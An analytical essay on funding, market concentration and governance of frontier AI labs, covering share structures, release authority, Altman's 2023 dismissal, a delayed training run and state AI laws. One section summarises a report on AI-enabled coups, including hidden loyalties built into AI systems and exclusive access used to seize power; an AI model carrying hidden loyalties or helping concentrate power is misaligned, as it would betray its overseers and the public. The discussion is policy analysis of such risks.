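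It is uncertain whether this will last. Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo, says that no lab's lead is permanent because new models keep coming out. Tunguz expects companies to settle on one or two suppliers, as they did with cloud computing, and to leave a task with whichever model first does it well. Agents could make this more likely, because a company that builds them with one lab's tools may have to rebuild them to switch labs. Marshall found that 52 of 75 companies using OpenAI's agent tools had made them their main platform, compared with 17 of 45 using Anthropic's. The sample is too small to show much about the difference between the labs, but it shows that many companies now build around a single supplier's tools.

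### What new labs have got for their money

xAI's Grok-2 was among the three highest-ranked models 17 months after the lab's founding in March 2023. Korinek and Vipra took this as proof that anyone willing to spend enough could challenge the leaders. By August 2026, under SpaceX, its Grok 4.6 matched the score that had led Artificial Analysis's index in July. The share of Ramp's businesses paying SpaceXAI rose by 2.2 points in October, and Kharazian expects a three-way race that will push prices down further. But in Menlo's September estimates, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the open-weight models accounted for about 99% of spending on models, which leaves SpaceXAI with around 1% at most.

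Labs with less money have fared worse. Thinking Machines, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, and Reflection AI each raised $2 billion in 2025, but their models scored less than half as high as the leader's on the November index. Both publish their models' weights, but Chinese models account for 89% of American businesses' spending on open-weight models, including 61% for Moonshot's Kimi models. Meta's Llama has 7%, and everyone else, including Thinking Machines, Reflection and Mistral, shares the other 4%. Open-weight models make up only 4% of these businesses' total spending on models, so that last group's combined share of the total is less than 0.2%.

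Two of the best-funded new labs aren't yet trying to win these customers. Safe Superintelligence raised $3 billion by the spring of 2025 and another $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its founders said at its launch that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and that it would do nothing else until then. Prometheus, which is building AI for engineering and manufacturing, started in November 2025 with $6.2 billion and raised at least $1 billion more in the second quarter of 2026. Investors still back newcomers, but the rounds named here for Thinking Machines, Reflection, Safe Superintelligence and Prometheus total about $19 billion, less than a third of what Anthropic raised in May.

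### Labs that gave up their independence

Some startups stopped competing after a hiring deal, in which a larger company hires the founders and much of the staff and pays to license the startup's technology. Microsoft's deal for Inflection's staff included $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept in June 2024, and Google did so with Character.AI that August. Korinek and Vipra call these deals "acquisitions-by-proxy" because the startup still legally exists but its ability to compete moves to the larger company.

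Competition authorities can treat the hiring of a lab's team as a merger. In September 2024, the UK's CMA decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team qualified, but cleared it because Inflection had been too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. That is reasonable for a lab that had fallen behind, but losing its staff also removes its chance to catch up.

Staff leave partly to get more compute. Korinek and Vipra point out that researchers want to work where they have enough computing power to build the most advanced models, so a lab that can't afford it risks losing staff as well as customers. In all three deals, the buyer was a large technology company spending its own profits, so venture money did not end these startups' independence. But failing to raise enough of it probably made them more willing to sell.

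### Did the large rounds create rivals to Google?

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were three of the five labs with the most compute at the end of 2025. Without billions from outside investors they couldn't have bought it, and the frontier might have consisted of Google and Meta. Google looked like the natural leader in 2022 because its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it made its own AI chips and had enormous profits. Four years later, in Menlo's data, it had 9% of business spending on direct access to models, and two companies that began as startups had 86%.

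Some of that rivalry might have appeared anyway. Microsoft and Amazon had the money to build frontier models themselves, and might have tried harder if they hadn't been able to invest in OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors could also have spread their money more evenly. The $217 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic raised in the first half of 2026 would have given 20 labs almost $11 billion each. That is more than Moonshot had raised in total by September, though it would have paid for less than a year of research computing at Anthropic's pace. Spreading the money this way would probably have put more labs close behind the frontier but slowed progress at the frontier itself, which only some customers would prefer.

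Large rounds can also hurt competition directly. OpenAI asked investors in its October 2024 round, including Nvidia, not to back its rivals, though Nvidia still agreed to invest in Anthropic 13 months later. Investors' money can also let a lab charge prices that a poorer competitor can't match. Korinek and Vipra mention signs that labs were selling below cost in 2023, but caution that this is hard to establish in a young industry with high fixed costs. Every long chip contract a rich lab signs also leaves less capacity for others. Marciniak makes a similar point about cloud companies, which can reserve scarce chips for themselves and build their own models into software that customers already use.

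### Rivalry now and entry later

Three or four strong competitors can be enough to keep prices reasonable. In the standard model used above, two equal companies charge twice their running cost, three charge 1.5 times, ten 1.11 times and 25 1.04 times. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses the same relationship to show that most of the fall in prices comes from moving from a monopoly to a small group of competitors. Losing OpenAI, whose sales stalled in the autumn, would therefore harm customers far more than the failure of several trailing labs.

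Open-weight models also limit what the leading labs can charge, at least for easier work. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that cheap Chinese models hadn't visibly reduced the number of businesses paying OpenAI or Anthropic. But businesses can spend less while remaining customers, and Ramp reports that some now use standard models by default and keep the most expensive ones for hard tasks. Frontier models still accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, slightly more than the month before.

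Strong competition among the existing labs doesn't mean a new one could enter the market. A company deciding whether to enter has to consider what it would earn against competitors that have already made their investments and will cut prices to keep their customers. The cost of entry has also risen steeply. Vipra and Korinek put the cost of training GPT-4 at over $100 million, while Anthropic now spends about $13 billion a year on research computing. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers one model and the second includes all of Anthropic's experiments, but a new lab would need to run experiments too.

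In 2023 Vipra and Korinek also described how entry could become much harder. If models became able to improve themselves, even slightly, only incumbents that immediately invested even more would gain lasting advantages. Anthropic's McCandlish expects AI systems to take over more of the research into better training methods. A lab whose models do much of its research would improve faster the more compute it had, and a newcomer could no longer count on catching up by copying published ideas or hiring a few of the leader's researchers.

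## Who controls the labs, and so the most capable systems?

If latecomers can no longer catch up, it matters a great deal who runs the leading labs. A lab's shareholders are often not the people who choose its directors, and neither group necessarily decides what the lab trains, what it releases and who may use its systems. Amazon, for example, owns slightly more of Anthropic than the seven co-founders do together, but it has no general votes, while the founders have a majority.

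### Shares and seats on the board

| Company | Largest known holders | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft about 27%, OpenAI Foundation about 26% (October 2025) | The Foundation chooses all of them |
| Anthropic | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4%, seven co-founders about 13% (November 2026) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses four, the co-founders three |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk, with about 42% of the shares and 79% of the votes before the merger with xAI | Musk |
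| Alphabet, which owns Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with a little over a tenth of the shares and just over half the votes | Page and Brin, if they agree |

The OpenAI percentages date from October 2025, when the company turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' interests. The March 2026 round sold about 14% of OpenAI to new investors. Unless Microsoft and the Foundation bought more shares, their stakes would fall to about 23% and 22% once all that money arrives. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the Foundation can appoint and remove every director under a memorandum with California's attorney general, regardless of the size of its stake.

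Musk, Page and Brin rely on a simpler device, shares with extra votes. An owner with 10% of a company's shares has 53% of the votes if those shares carry ten votes each and the rest carry one. Such shares are common among technology companies. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites Ritter's count that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share.

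### Anthropic's five kinds of share

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, staff and co-founders | 49.9% of general votes between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
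| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |

Any four of the seven co-founders can decide how the Class F share votes, according to Wise (2026) in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they can't form a majority, the share follows the split among Class A voters. The founders also vote their own Class A shares, about 3.2% of that class each, according to ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026). Those shares add 11 percentage points to the Class F vote, giving the founders about 61% of the total when they agree. The Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. Anthropic's directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so shareholders can replace them only slowly.

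The trust, the more unusual part, has five trustees, who choose their own successors. One trustee seat was vacant at the time of the listing. The trust began in 2023 with the right to elect one of Anthropic's five directors. Its share of board seats was to grow with time or as Anthropic reached fundraising milestones, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Raising more capital could therefore increase the trust's power over the company.

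The trust's majority is less secure than it looks, because the trust doesn't fully control one of its four seats. When it names a director to that seat, or removes one without alleging misconduct, a committee of the board can refuse and put the decision to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report on the prospectus. The founders elect three directors, so they need only that fourth seat for a majority. One of the founders, Daniela Amodei, sits on the committee. Mowshowitz is probably referring to this arrangement when he says that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

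Venture investors lost their seat on Anthropic's board when the company listed. Until then, holders of voting preferred shares elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). Investors normally give up such seats when a company lists, but they usually then share in electing the whole board. Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the founders' control before the listing, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The shareholders may have valued the chance to sell more than the votes.

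### Who can stop a release?

Electing directors gives only indirect control over individual models. At OpenAI, an internal group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision and halt a release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

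Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that this protects the public better than earlier proposals did. But many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, and she thinks it would be hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, which partly addresses her concern.

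Anthropic's prospectus doesn't make clear who makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, said he had found no explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board. At SpaceX, Musk is both chief executive and controlling shareholder, so he can replace the board that oversees him.

These executives also decide who gets access to their models. OpenAI withheld its Astra models from Cursor for three months, and Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access in less than a week. Shareholders have no say in these decisions, which can determine whether another company succeeds or fails.

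### What investors can and cannot force

Investors in OpenAI and Anthropic can't vote out the leadership, and they would struggle to challenge it in court. Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue over how a public benefit corporation balances profit against its purpose only if they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Directors have wide discretion over that balance. This protects a board that makes a costly safety decision, but it also protects one that neglects safety, because the people the public purpose is meant to benefit can't sue under this law.

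Investors have more influence before they hand over their money. Amazon's conditional $35 billion, for example, gives OpenAI a reason to move faster. A lab that needs another round soon, as OpenAI does, has to consider what the next investors want.

Anthropic has much more freedom for now. Its commitments for the 12 months after September come to $70.7 billion, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*, and its reserves and the money from its listing would cover them more than three times over. But it can meet its contracts in later years only if sales keep growing. Suppliers also have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw some of its financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent, though Zinner notes that this doesn't show any supplier has used these rights to press the company.

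Shareholders can also put pressure on a listed company by selling, even if they have no votes. A lower share price makes it more expensive to pay staff in shares and to raise money.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's investors had no formal power over its board, which belonged to a nonprofit and had no duty to act in their interests. On November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no details. The other director, Greg Brockman, lost his position as chairman and resigned from the company the same day.

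Investors spent the weekend pressing the board to reverse its decision. Microsoft announced early on Monday that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed. By late Tuesday the company had agreed to reinstate Altman, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

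Money helped make the threat serious. OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale would probably have collapsed along with the company. Microsoft had the cash and computing power to offer jobs to the whole staff, as well as a licence to OpenAI's technology. The board kept its legal power throughout, but if it had held out, it might have been left running a company with almost no staff.

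The case is weaker evidence that investors overruled a safety decision. An independent review later found that the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety. Employees may have been loyal to Altman or angry that nobody explained the decision, and they might have wanted him back even if they had no shares to sell. The CMA also found that Microsoft did not drive events. The board might have kept more of the staff on its side if it had publicly given a specific reason.

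Later reforms haven't removed the staff's leverage. If Anthropic's trust appointed directors who dismissed Dario Amodei, employees could still leave for a competitor, and most of the company's large suppliers could afford to hire them.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

On November 30, 2026, eleven days after Anthropic went public, Amodei revealed that the company had delayed training its next model (Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that pretraining will start at least six weeks late, in January instead of November. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No incident prompted the decision.

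Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Both can be right, because Anthropic's experiments continue while the large run waits. Lifland expects a larger effect from Anthropic's other experiment, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. He estimates that continuing this practice would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and of nearly all office work by about four.

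The delay shows that a newly listed lab can put off a major project for safety without its investors stopping it. The investors could not have stopped it, because the founders and the trust together control the board. They did not obviously object either, and Anthropic's shares kept rising that week, though its coming entry into the Nasdaq-100 could explain much of the rise.

The six-week delay is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would give up a lot of money for safety. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway, which outsiders can't check. A delay that lost Anthropic its lead or a large customer would be much stronger evidence.

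In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks for laws that would bind every frontier lab. A common rule would let a company slow down without losing ground to its competitors, as it would if it slowed down alone.

### The fear of a few people with decisive capabilities

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research group Forethought by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes a detailed case for worrying about concentrated control. Anyone trying to seize a country has always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, who can stop the attempt if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a small group would no longer need their consent.

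The report identifies three ways this could happen. A leader could replace people with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Insiders could build hidden loyalties into systems that others believe are neutral, including military ones. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. Exclusive access is the most closely related to funding, because it requires one project to get well ahead. Both lab executives and heads of state could gain it, since a government could take over a leading lab or give its own officials privileged access.

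The main objection is that no lab has such a lead. American labs are a few months apart, and the best open-weight models are not far behind them. A coup would also have to defeat armed forces and courts that don't depend on any one lab's model. Davidson and his co-authors could reply that a lead of a few months could grow quickly if AI systems were doing most of the research. The strength of the argument therefore depends much more on how much AI speeds up research, which is uncertain, than on today's funding shares.

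### The case for having only a few labs

Others see advantages in having few developers. A government can put inspectors inside four companies more easily than inside forty. Labs with few rivals may also feel less pressure to cut corners. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between AI teams that could gain speed by neglecting safety. They found that adding teams can make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

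If n equally good labs each reach some level of capability at a random moment within the same year, the average gap between the first and the second is 12/(n + 1) months.

| Number of labs | Average lead of the first lab | Share of that lead used up by a six-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 months | 35% |
| 3 | 3 months | 46% |
| 5 | 2 months | 69% |
| 11 | 1 month | 138% |

With two labs, the leader can usually afford to wait six weeks and still come first. With 11 it usually can't.

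But the table also shows that concentration achieves little on its own. Cutting five labs to three gives the leader only one more month, while Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Fewer labs may not compete less intensely either. The two richest, OpenAI and Anthropic, have increased their spending on computing several-fold a year while competing with each other. A regulator that oversees three companies, each worth more than a trillion dollars, may depend on them for expertise and face heavy lobbying from them.

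Competition between labs can also weaken one lab's refusal. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The US Defense Department moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and within a day OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which OpenAI said kept similar limits. A single dominant lab could have held out for longer, but the public would have depended entirely on that lab's judgement.

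Whether a few labs are safer than many depends largely on whether anyone outside the labs can stop them from training or releasing a model. Lifland supports giving governments that power, despite what he calls "many huge problems", because he trusts companies less to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. People who worry about coups need not object, because the power to block a model is much less dangerous than exclusive use of it, and several bodies can each have the power to block.

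### What spreads control

Publishing a model's weights spreads control most completely, because the developer can't take them back. The developer also loses the power to stop misuse, and users still need chips to run the model. Companies can stop publishing weights for new models whenever they like, as Meta did when it kept Muse Wonder closed. Open-weight models therefore weaken control over capabilities that are some months old far more than control over the newest ones.

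Public computing programmes are too small to produce a rival lab. The UK's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol cost about £225 million, roughly what Anthropic spent on research computing every eight days in the first half of 2026. The comparison understates the machine's value, because it will run for years. Its more realistic use is to let academics study and test models without asking a lab for computing time, which helps whoever oversees the labs.

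Staff have the strongest record of influencing labs, since OpenAI's employees reversed a board decision in four days. Amodei says recruits also have a quieter influence. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. However, staff own shares and benefit from growth, so they won't always press for caution. They will also have less leverage if AI systems take over more of the research, because a threat to leave matters less to a lab that needs fewer people.

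Customers can leave too, and many already pay two labs. But they choose mostly on quality and price, and a company that switches to a better model has no particular reason to care who controls the lab that makes it.

The main AI laws written so far can leave small developers mostly alone because a handful of companies train nearly all the leading American models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the same revenue threshold for its main duties, and the companies training the leading models all far exceed it. An Illinois law will require large developers to have independent audits every year from 2028.

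Revenue is an imperfect guide to capability. Safe Superintelligence, which has no plans to sell anything yet, could train a very capable model while staying below the laws' revenue threshold. Spending on computing would be a better measure for regulating such a lab. If training gets cheaper, more companies could reach dangerous capabilities with little revenue, and the laws would not cover them.

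The legal definition of a frontier model has a similar gap. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but Kaplan says most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer. Anthropic still has to publish a framework if it has trained one model above that threshold, but some of its duties apply only when it releases such a model.

Penalties under the RAISE Act are small compared with the sums the labs handle. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law will probably work mainly by making incidents public, so that customers, staff and legislators can act on them.
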